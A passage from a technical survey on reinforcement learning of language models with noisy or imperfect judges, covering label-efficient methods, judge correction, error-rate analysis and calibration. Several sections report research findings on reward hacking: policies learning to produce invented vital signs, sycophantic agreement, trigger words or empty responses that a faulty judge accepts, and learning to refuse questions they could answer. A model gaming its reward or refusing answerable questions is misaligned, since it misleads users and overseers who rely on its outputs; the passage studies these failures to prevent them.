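$$s = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\sigma_k d_k$$

where $\sigma_k$ is +1 for rollouts with the majority answer and −1 for the others. Suppose five rollouts share the majority answer with $d=0.4$, and three others have $d=-0.2$. The score is $(5\times0.4+3\times0.2)/8=0.325$. If the signs of $d$ were reversed, the votes would be the same but the score would be −0.325. GeoMin can therefore reject a wrong majority that looks identical to a right one in the vote counts.

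GeoMin spends the first 100 of its 400 steps on labelled problems alone, because the untrained model's hidden states don't separate correct from incorrect rollouts well. During these steps, it triples the advantages on problems where correct and incorrect rollouts overlap. It then fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and trains on problems that more probably belong to the higher curve.

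Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on hard problems from DeepMath-103K, with labels for 10% of them:

| Training | Mathematics | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Majority vote, no labels | 42.7 | 67.0 |
| Majority vote, 10% labels | 43.2 | 67.8 |
| TraPO, 10% labels | 43.8 | 67.2 |
| GeoMin, 10% labels | 47.9 | 69.5 |
| All labels | 46.7 | 70.0 |

GeoMin's mathematics average was 44.2% with labels for 1% of the problems, 46.9% with 5% and 48.4% with 20%. When trained on only the labelled 10% of problems, it reached 46.2%, half a point below full supervision. As with TraPO, the labelled problems account for most of the gain. The comparison with full supervision isn't quite like for like either, because the fully supervised run used standard GRPO without the tripled advantages.

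TraPO did much worse here than in its own paper. Its lead over a simple mixture with majority voting shrank from 3.4 points to 0.6. The two papers share their first two authors, so unfamiliarity with the implementation is unlikely to explain the drop. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to TraPO's strict selection. TraPO selected only 12.3% of the unlabelled problems whose majority answer was right, while GeoMin selected 88.5%. The majority answer was right on 81.8% of the problems TraPO selected and 89.5% of those GeoMin selected. On a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, TraPO averaged 39.1%, below the simple mixture's 40.8%, while GeoMin averaged 45.3%.

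GeoMin's directions might partly encode difficulty instead of correctness, since the labelled correct rollouts come disproportionately from easier problems. The high precision suggests the score is useful either way, but a score based on difficulty would be least reliable on problems that look easy but that the policy gets wrong.

### Correcting a judge before training on it

When a task has no short correct answer, as with writing a medical note, each label has to be a judgment of a particular response. A common approach is to sample responses from the current policy, have experts score them, and use the scores to correct the judge. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) shows why this can fail.

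Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the corrected judge's score, and $\rho$ the distribution from which we sample the responses to label. The analysis assumes that training on a reward $f$ multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta f}$ and then normalises, as in the sharpening theorem. The strength $\eta$ is the inverse of the KL penalty. The regret is how much worse the policy does after training on $r$ than it would have done after training on $h$, measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

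$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\eta}{2}\; C\; \mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r)$$

The variance measures the judge's remaining error on the kind of responses we labelled. A constant error has zero variance and cancels in training. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio between a response's probability after training and its probability under $\rho$. We take this maximum over all policies trained on mixtures of $r$ and $h$, since we don't know $h$.

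Suppose the judge overrates 1% of the policy's responses by 2 points and scores the rest correctly. The variance of its error is only $4\times0.01\times0.99\approx0.04$, so the judge looks accurate. But if training raises the share of those responses to 50%, $C$ is at least 50 and the product is at least about 2. A small average error on the policy's typical responses therefore doesn't guarantee a small error after training, because training moves the policy towards whatever the judge overrates.

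More labels of the same kind reduce the variance slowly if few of them are for the overrated responses. Envelope sampling reduces $C$ instead. It assumes that $h$ and $r$ both lie within a certain distance of the uncorrected judge $j$. For each response, it finds the highest probability that training on any reward within this distance could produce, then rescales these maxima to sum to 1. The resulting envelope distribution has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor.

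The maximum depends only on $s$, the response's probability under a policy trained on the uncorrected judge:

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)e^{-\eta\sigma}}, \qquad \sigma=\min\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\,S\right\}$$

$M$ limits how far the true reward typically departs from the judge, and $S$ limits the largest difference in the error between any two responses. If $\eta\sigma=5$, the envelope is 0.99 for a response with $s=0.5$ and 0.60 for one with $s=0.01$. The first response's envelope value is only 1.7 times the second's, although the trained policy makes it 50 times as probable.

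To sample from the envelope, one can train a policy on the faulty judge, draw responses from it, and keep the rarer ones more often. This takes an extra training run. For long responses, every $s$ is tiny, and the envelope is almost the same as the faulty policy's own distribution unless $\eta S$ is very large. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that favoring rarer responses was still necessary when the judge overrated several bad outputs by different amounts.

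### A hundred rare mistakes

We can count the labels in a simplified case. The policy can produce one good output, with a true reward of 0, or any of $K$ bad outputs, each with a true reward of −1. The bad outputs are equally probable, with total probability $\varepsilon$. The judge gives the good output a score of 0 and each bad output a positive score $\gamma$. A label corrects the judge's score only for the labeled output.

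Take $K=100$ bad outputs, a total probability of $\varepsilon=1\%$ and an allowed failure probability of $\delta=5\%$. By the theorem, samples from the untrained policy leave errors in place for any number of labels up to

$$\frac{K}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{K}{8\ln(1/\delta)} = 5000\times\ln 4.17 \approx 7{,}143$$

About 71 of these labels would fall on bad outputs, but some outputs would get more than one, so on average 49 of the 100 bad outputs would have no label. The theorem guarantees only that, with at least 95% probability, 12 or more would have no label.

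Before training, 12 bad outputs have a total probability of 0.12%. Training multiplies the probability of each, relative to the good output, by a factor of $e^{\eta\gamma}$, which the theorem requires to be at least 99. The 12 outputs end up with about 11% of the probability if the factor is 99, and 92% if it is 10,000.

With envelope samples, the number of labels that suffices is

$$2(K+1)\ln\frac{K}{\delta} = 202\times\ln 2000 \approx 1{,}536$$

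Under the theorem's conditions, every bad output has a probability of at least 1/202 in the envelope. The chance that 1,536 draws all miss a particular bad output is at most $e^{-1536/202}$, or 0.05%. With 100 bad outputs, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. If the draws include all 100, the corrected judge penalises every bad output, and training pushes their total probability below the original 1%.

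Ordinary sampling still fails with 7,143 labels. To find all 100 bad outputs with 95% probability, it would need about 76,000 labels, roughly 50 times as many as envelope sampling. The theorem also shows that no sampling distribution can reliably succeed with 71 labels or fewer. Envelope sampling is optimal in the sense that the number of labels it needs grows with $K$ at the same rate as this lower bound.

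These counts depend heavily on the assumption that labels don't generalise. A person who sees three notes with invented blood pressures can write a rule against all such notes, so a few labels may be enough. Platt scaling generalises too, but only through the score, so it can't separate a bad response from a good one with the same score. The theorem also assumes strong optimisation, exact training and correct labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that one usually can't verify the assumption about the judge's distance from the truth.

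### Clinical notes and flattering answers

In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and Qwen3-8B judged how complete they were. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a pulse or temperature that the conversation never mentioned. GPT-5.6 Terra scored eight notes for each sampling method, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's instructions on the basis of these scores. The policy then trained on the new judge for up to 128 DPO updates. The results are averages over three random seeds:

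| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

If 1.6% of ordinary notes have this flaw, a sample of eight has only a 12% chance of including at least one such note, so the corrected instructions would usually miss the flaw. The difference in quality between the two corrected judges was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the trained policy was barely better than the untrained one (0.658 against 0.651). No physician scored any notes, and GPT-5.6 Terra also supplied the quality scores, so the experiment shows closer agreement with that model but doesn't establish that the notes are safer.

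The second experiment is closer to the theorem. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only that answer or the correct one. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Simulated training with a judge that rewards agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels on ordinary samples, the error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 envelope labels it fell to 2.1%.

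The questions had 116 possible answers. Collecting a label for each took about 450 envelope draws or more than 14,000 ordinary ones. These counts include repeated draws of the same answer, which needs only one label, so it is fairer to count only different answers. After 58 different answers were labeled, the error rate was 36.9% with ordinary samples and 19.4% with envelope samples. The task is still artificial, because anyone who knows which of two answers is right can label both at once.

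### Comparing label budgets

The published label counts range from eight to several thousand, but a label doesn't mean the same thing in each case:

| Method | Labels | Other supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, as run in *TraPO* | None | A validation set to choose the checkpoint |
| *TraPO* | Answers to 1,000 or 4,000 problems | A validation set to choose the checkpoint |
| CARE, by Wang and colleagues | About 7,000 requests for answers | Share of trusted prompts set for each model |
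| GeoMin, by Zhu and colleagues | Answers to 10% of problems | Settings compared on the test benchmarks |
| Calibrated judge, by Agnihotri and Kapoor | Verdicts on 1,024 responses | A judge about 15 times the policy's size |
| Envelope sampling, by Dandapanthula and colleagues | Scores for 8 notes | Two GPT-5.6 models to score notes and rewrite instructions |

A reference answer to a problem can check every rollout for that problem in every pass. With eight rollouts per problem, TraPO used its 1,000 answers to check 64,000 rollouts during the eight warm-up passes alone. Because a verdict on one response applies only to that response, 1,000 answers supply far more training signal than 1,024 verdicts.

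The number of labels needed also depends on how they are used. Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so about a thousand labels is plenty, as long as the labeled responses resemble the ones the judge will score in training. CARE uses its labels to train two neural classifiers and also directly in the policy update. The eight clinical notes were enough because a strong language model could turn them into a general rule. Some labels are also easier to get than others. An answer key for competition mathematics may already exist, while each clinical label takes a physician's time.

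The reference answer to a mathematics problem stays correct however much the policy changes. Labels on old responses also stay correct, but they may no longer reflect the judge's errors on new responses, in which case the judge may need refitting.

### How unsupervised is "unsupervised"?

TraPO, CARE and GeoMin all use true answers in training and call their methods semi-supervised or active. The calibrated judge and the clinical-note experiment use labels or stronger models before training the policy, so none of the five is strictly unsupervised. The policy update in majority voting is unsupervised, but the reported results often depend on labels in other ways.

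Choosing when to stop is the most important of these. *TraPO* used a validation set to select the best checkpoint for every model it trained, including those trained without labels. Wang and colleagues define their goal as the performance of the best checkpoint. If a method improves and then collapses, reporting its best checkpoint can hide the collapse from the final table. Someone without labels couldn't pick the same checkpoint from the reward alone.

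Labels used for tuning are harder to count. Wang and colleagues set CARE's share of trusted prompts to 10% for the smallest Qwen model after finding that larger shares let in more wrong pseudo-labels, and they needed true answers to detect those errors. Zhu and colleagues compared several values of GeoMin's three main settings on the same benchmarks they used for the final results. The 20% and 10% budgets don't include these labels.

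A set of labels used only to decide when to stop training could be small. If a policy's accuracy is about 60%, sampling one response to each of 200 labelled problems measures it with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse, and the same 200 labels can be reused at every checkpoint. Choosing between two methods whose accuracies differ by one percentage point would take thousands of labels.

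## How judge errors enter the policy update

Labeled data can show how often a judge is wrong, but the effect of its errors on training also depends on which responses it gets wrong. If the errors depend only on whether a response is correct, they weaken the update without changing its expected direction, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Real judges also make errors that depend on the question or on how the response is written. A policy can learn to produce the responses such a judge wrongly accepts, so even a judge that makes few errors at first can ruin a training run.

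### Youden's J and the advantage

Take a judge that gives a reward of 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Youden's J is the difference, $J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$. If a share $p$ of the rollouts is right and the judge's errors depend on nothing else, the average reward is

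$$\mu = p\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{FPR} + pJ$$

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \mathrm{TPR}-\mu = (1-p)J, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \mathrm{FPR}-\mu = -pJ$$

The gap between them is $J$, whatever share of the answers is right. (In a group of $G$ rollouts, both advantages shrink by a factor of $1-1/G$, because each rollout counts towards its own group mean.)

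Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and 20% of the answers are right. Then $J$ is 0.6, the average reward is 0.42, and the advantages are +0.48 for right answers and −0.12 for wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 18 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so only 43% of the rewarded answers are right. Learning still goes the right way, because a right answer is three times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one. (The AUROC of a yes/no judge is $(1+J)/2$, which is 0.8 here.)

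GRPO divides the gap by the rewards' standard deviation, $\sqrt{0.42\times0.58}\approx0.49$, which makes it 1.22. With a perfect judge, the standard deviation would be 0.40 and the gap 2.5. The judge's errors therefore cut the expected update to 60% of its full size under Dr. GRPO and to 49% under GRPO. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, judge errors multiply the expected update by $J$ under Dr. GRPO, and under GRPO by $J$ times the standard deviation of perfect rewards divided by that of the actual ones. The random flips that Wilson and colleagues tested are a special case in which both error rates are $\varepsilon$ and $J = 1-2\varepsilon$.

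### What J predicts for a whole run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this result to a model of training called RLVεR. In its simplest version, the policy chooses between one right and one wrong answer. The expected push on the log-odds of the right answer is $p(1-p)$ times the advantage gap $J/\sigma$, and a small change in the log-odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With learning rate $\eta$, the probability of a right answer therefore changes at the rate

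$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Only $J$ can be negative, so its sign determines the direction:

- **Learning ($J>0$).** The probability of a right answer rises towards 1.
- **Neutral ($J=0$).** It doesn't change systematically.
- **Anti-learning ($J<0$).** It falls towards 0.

If the policy never produces the right answer, $p$ is zero and stays there, however good the judge is.

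Rad and colleagues describe the effect of errors when $J>0$ as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. They estimate that training takes about twice as long when $J$ is 0.5. By their own equation, this estimate is about right early in training but too low later. If both error rates are 25%, going from 50% to 80% accuracy takes about twice as long as with a perfect judge, but going from 50% to 99% takes about five times as long. The slowdown grows because, as the policy approaches perfect accuracy, a perfect judge's rewards become nearly identical, and dividing by their small standard deviation keeps the advantages large. A judge that rejects a quarter of right answers still gives mixed rewards, so dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the advantages much less.

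To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps. Unit tests determined which programs were correct, and the training code then flipped results at random to produce each value of $J$. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 12.8% |
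| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of $J$ in every case. But no noisy run caught up with the clean one in 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that they would end at the same accuracy. Accuracy also collapsed far faster at $J=-0.1$ than the model predicts. The speed should be proportional to $J$, yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points at −0.1 and rose by at most 3.2 points at 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that the deteriorating policy produced more responses that exceeded the length limit, which automatically got a reward of zero and would have lowered $J$ further.

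At $J=0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues attribute this to long-run learning speed, but their model predicts faster long-run learning without false negatives, the opposite of what they observed. The start of training explains the result better. When the language model is right only 13% of the time, a judge that rejects 70% of right answers and all wrong ones accepts very little. Its rewards therefore have a small standard deviation, and GRPO divides by that deviation, which enlarges the advantages. With groups of eight, the expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is about a quarter larger than for a judge that accepts all right answers and 70% of wrong ones.

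A KL penalty makes the end point depend on $J$ as well. In the analysis by El Mansouri and colleagues, training settles where the odds of a right answer equal the starting odds multiplied by $e^{J/(\beta\sigma)}$. With a penalty strength of $\beta=1$, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy ends at 68% with a perfect judge and 46% with the judge from the example. At a more typical strength of 0.001, both would end near 100%, so a small penalty can't cause a large loss of accuracy by itself.

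### Correcting for estimated error rates

If both error rates are known, a simple formula removes their effect on the average reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call it the backward correction:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

For the judge in the example, an accepted answer now gets a reward of 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.5. A right answer averages $0.9\times1.17-0.1\times0.5\approx1$ and a wrong one averages 0, the same averages a perfect judge would give.

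The formula only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation cancels its effect. Cai and colleagues therefore don't divide by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect judge's rewards would have.

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It replaces the advantage with $\mathrm{FNR}$ for accepted answers and $\mathrm{FNR}-1$ for rejected ones. In the example, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9, which average 0 for right answers and −0.6 for wrong ones. The update makes wrong answers less probable, and right answers become more probable only because the probabilities sum to 1.

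In the backward correction, misestimating the false positive rate in the numerator doesn't affect the update, because subtracting the group mean removes any constant. An error in the denominator, $J$, multiplies the update by the true $J$ divided by the estimate. If the true value is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.3, the update is twice as large as intended, and if the estimate is negative, the update reverses. In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Cai and colleagues found that underestimating the error rates did little harm, while overestimating them lowered accuracy. The forward correction was much less sensitive to these errors, probably because misestimating the false negative rate only shifts both weights by the same amount.

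El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the rates from 747 right and 747 wrong answers. By their theory, the estimate of $J$ is within about 0.11 of the true value, with 95% confidence. An error of 0.11 is 18% to 24% of $J$ for the two reward models they used in mathematics, but it could reverse the sign of the estimate for a judge whose $J$ is 0.1. They made the wrong answers by altering right ones, for example by changing a number, so the measured false positive rate may not match the rate on the policy's own mistakes.

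Both papers report gains with real judges. One of El Mansouri and colleagues' reward models rejected 39% of correct answers. Llama-3.2-1B trained on its rewards reached 52.5% on GSM8K without the correction and 59.2% with it. Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker and estimated its false negative rate during training by sending a tenth of the rejected answers to a small language model. Correcting for this rate raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points for four policies.

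It isn't clear why the corrections help. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, point out that Cai and colleagues' correction is effectively a change in the learning rate. A correction that uses one pair of error rates for all prompts can't identify which verdicts are wrong. In one of El Mansouri and colleagues' tests with artificial errors, the corrected Llama policy reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for the same model trained on perfect rewards. At best, the correction restores the average update that perfect rewards would give, so something else must have contributed, perhaps larger reward updates relative to the KL penalty. Cai and colleagues also appear to compare their corrections with ordinary GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, so part of their gain could come from dropping that division.

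Calibration narrows the gap between the rewards for accepted and rejected answers, while the backward correction widens it. In the example, 43% of accepted answers and 3% of rejected ones are right, so the calibrated rewards are 0.43 and 0.03. Before rounding, they differ by 0.39, compared with 1.67 for the backward-corrected rewards. If the judge were weaker on another kind of prompt, accepting 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, the gap would be only 0.06 with calibration and 10 with the backward correction. Calibration therefore makes the policy learn less from prompts on which the judge is unreliable. The backward correction gives every prompt its full expected update, but this makes the updates on those prompts very noisy.

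### Random flips and wrong labels

Some studies conclude that policies tolerate very noisy rewards, while others find that noise does serious damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies and found that most of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of error.

Some of the evidence for tolerance comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which flipped all the rewards for a random share of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% with none flipped. The average $J$ at 40% is 0.2, so the model should still learn, but more slowly. At 50%, $J$ is zero and the policy didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4, so a positive $J$ doesn't guarantee learning.

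The Qwen result is also weaker evidence than it looks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.4% on the same benchmark before training. A starting score of 4.82% therefore probably means that most answers were in the wrong format, which the policy could learn to fix even from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi also report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. $J$ is zero for random rewards, so RLVεR predicts no gain. Llama and OLMo models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse. Proposed explanations for Qwen's gain include GRPO's limits on update size and test problems that leaked into Qwen's earlier training data.

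In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that the supposedly 100% wrong labels in earlier experiments included correct ones. Once they removed these, a model trained on wrong labels performed 8–10% worse in mathematics than one trained on correct labels. Real annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12% on the task of turning questions into database queries.

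In the mathematics experiments, the wrong labels were wrong answers the model had given. With such a label, every right answer gets a reward of zero, and a wrong answer gets 1 if it matches the label. $J$ is therefore zero or negative on that prompt, and training reinforces a specific mistake the model already tends to make. Flipped rewards, by contrast, reward all wrong answers equally. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues' forward correction failed on the model-generated wrong labels even when it was given the true share of wrong labels.

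The studies differ more in their conclusions than in their figures. Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.8 points when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions. When its own wrong answers were used as labels, the average loss on mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Lv and colleagues would call a loss of a few points tolerable, while Zhu and Kang stress that existing algorithms don't recover the lost points.

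### Errors shared within a group

Flipping all the rewards in a group can do less harm than flipping a few. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested both on programming problems. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation score within two points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

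Groups in which every answer is wrong may explain this. If all eight rewards in such a group flip together, they are still identical and the advantages are zero. If only one flips at random, GRPO gives that wrong answer an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38. If each reward flips independently with a probability of 10%, at least one of the eight flips in 57% of groups.

Real errors often fall on several rollouts in the same group. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 24,998 mathematics prompts and scored them with rule-based checkers. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. Eight rollouts therefore give only as much information about the error rate as

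$$\frac{8}{1+7\times0.53}\approx1.7$$

independent ones. The correlation was high for answers containing fractions or square roots and close to zero for answers with units. Part of it may only reflect that some prompts are harder than others, which Xin's analysis can't separate from shared answer formats.

Shared errors aren't always harmful. If a checker rejects every answer to a prompt, including correct ones whose format it can't parse, all the rewards are zero and the prompt has no effect on the update.

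Majority voting has a worse problem, because a wrong majority rejects every right answer and rewards a wrong one. $J$ then depends on the prompt:

| Votes | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer has the majority | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five votes for one wrong answer, three for the right one | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Ten votes for one wrong answer, two for the right one, 52 scattered | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 |

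On a prompt with a wrong majority, $J$ is −1 if all the wrong answers agree, and closer to zero if they are scattered.

Averaging $J$ over all prompts hides this split. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, and the majority is right on 70 prompts and wrong on 30. The average $J$ is $0.7-0.3=0.4$, and for random errors RLVεR would predict that accuracy eventually reaches 100%. But if the prompts didn't affect one another, the policy would converge to the right answer on 70 prompts and the wrong one on 30, so accuracy would stop at 70%, however many rollouts each vote used. In practice, updates on the 70 prompts can also correct answers to the other 30, as Wilson and colleagues observed early in training.

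### Errors the policy can learn to produce

Egashira and colleagues studied errors that depend on a feature of the response. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract decimal numbers and built specific errors into the judge. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90%.

False negatives mostly delayed learning, because the policy could avoid the responses that the judge wrongly rejected. In the most extreme test, the judge rejected every answer in English, so Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

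False positives could stop the model from learning. When the judge accepted answers close to the correct number, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then received a reward, and accuracy stalled. In another test, a judge that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number made fewer errors at the start, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo.

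Egashira and colleagues also tested judges that accepted any response containing a particular word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with correct rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi. It stalled at 64.3% when the judge accepted responses containing one word and fell to 0.6% when it accepted those containing another.

A good judge can stop being useful as training changes the policy. Suppose 20% of responses are right, 4% are wrong but have a feature that the judge always accepts, and 76% are wrong without it. The judge accepts all right answers and only 5% of wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.95. If training multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, as in the sharpening formula, right answers stay five times as common as wrong ones with the feature. Once the rejected responses have disappeared, accuracy is 83%. But every remaining wrong answer has the feature, so the false positive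 rate is 100%, $J$ is zero and learning stops.

The result can be worse when the policy carries the feature from one prompt to another. On a prompt where the policy never finds the right answer, the judge rewards only the feature. If the policy learns the feature there and then uses it everywhere, it can start to fail on prompts it used to answer correctly.

Whether this happens depends on how common the feature is and whether it goes with right or wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues measure the second with the conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the responses that have the feature:

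$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}A_i^*$$

Here $S$ is the set of responses with the feature, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that response $i$ would have with a perfect judge. A separate policy was trained for each of many three-token phrases. Accuracy usually collapsed if the phrase was common and had a negative conditional advantage, and stalled if the conditional advantage was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training without doing harm.

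Cai and colleagues show that errors like these add a term to the expected update, which would otherwise be a smaller version of the correct one. The term is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the policy's gradient among equally correct responses, and it is zero if the errors are random. Error-rate corrections can't remove it because they apply the same pair of rates to responses with and without the feature. Training also makes the responses that a judge overrates more common, a danger that the regret bound of Dandapanthula and colleagues addresses.

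Cai and colleagues tested errors that varied with the answer's format. The judge accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in standard formats and 45% in others. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended at 17.6% accuracy, below its starting 20.3%, although $J$ was positive for both kinds of format. With the corrections, it reached between 31% and 32%. But format affected only how often the judge rejected right answers, so the policy had no feature it could use to get wrong answers reliably accepted.

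Correct rewards at regular intervals can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect judge at every tenth step, runs that would have stalled were mostly just delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect judge at every second step. In most cases the policy still learned to include the feature in every response, but alongside correct reasoning. The faulty judge then accepted every response, so it no longer affected the update, and the policy learned only from the steps with correct rewards.

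Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. In figures Gupta and Joshi cite for MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. $J$ is 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the language model, so RLVεR predicts that training would work with either. In another study they cite, five of ten mathematics runs with a language-model judge collapsed, mostly because the policy had found one kind of empty response that the judge accepted.

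### Inherited blind spots

A policy can also learn a judge's tendency to reject answers to a whole category of questions. Yue and Vance (2026) found this across 814 training runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

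One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, gave each answer a probability of being correct. With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, it approved many wrong answers, and the policies learned to answer almost every question. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter thresholds. The strictest, 0.98, accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The judge gave "Rome" a score of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so at that threshold this correct answer earned no reward.

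Among the 750 training questions, the policy correctly answered twelve about capitals of former states, but the strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. On average, a correct answer to one of these questions earned $1/12\approx0.08$, much less than the 0.5 for abstaining. After 120 steps, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known before, none of which had appeared in training. It still knew most of them. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the correct capital for 94% of those it had refused.

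To check whether the twelve verdicts caused this, the researchers copied a judge's rejections and changed only those twelve. With a copy that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when all twelve verdicts were "correct" and 90% when all twelve were "incorrect". With a stricter copy, rejecting four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

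The policy's refusal rates differed more between topics than the judge's rejection rates did. A judge based on OLMo-2-13B rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with this judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. Judges' errors on individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. On training questions, judges rewarded wrong answers from the policies they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points.

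Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the problem. Per 100 new questions, policies trained by strict judges refused to give 25.5 answers they had known, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often but were trained with random rejections. Taking a majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges shared the same doubt and together rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. The two policies trained with these votes refused to give 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

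Platt scaling wouldn't remove this kind of error, because it applies one curve to every question. Using the probability itself as the reward might still have helped, though Yue and Vance don't report testing this. The answer "Rome" to the Roman Republic question would then have earned 0.96, well above the 0.5 for abstaining.

They tested a reward that needs no judge or labels. It favoured the most common answer among the untrained policy's samples, or abstention where those samples disagreed. On average, the trained policies scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, on a scale of 0 to 100, and they refused only 9% to 11% of the former capitals. The samples stayed fixed during training, so the policy couldn't reinforce its own new mistakes. The runs lasted only 120 steps and used a strong KL penalty of 0.2, so they don't show whether this reward would avoid the collapse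 that He and colleagues saw in long training.

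## Whether calibration survives changes in policy, difficulty and domain

A Platt fit becomes less reliable as the responses the judge scores diverge from those used for the fit. During training, the policy's answers drift, the problems may get harder or move to another subject, and the policy may become better at the task than its judge. Adjusting the fit's intercept restores calibration if only the share of correct answers changes, but rescaling can't recover the information lost when the judge starts to give high scores to wrong answers. In published tests, calibration held up over 100 steps with a judge much larger than the policy, while weaker judges deteriorated within a few dozen steps.

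### When the share of correct answers changes

The share of responses that are correct is called the base rate, $\pi$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response with score $s$ is correct are

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \frac{P(s\mid\text{correct})}{P(s\mid\text{wrong})}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If the score distributions for correct and wrong responses each stay the same, the first fraction on the right stays fixed, and a new base rate multiplies the odds by the same factor at every score.

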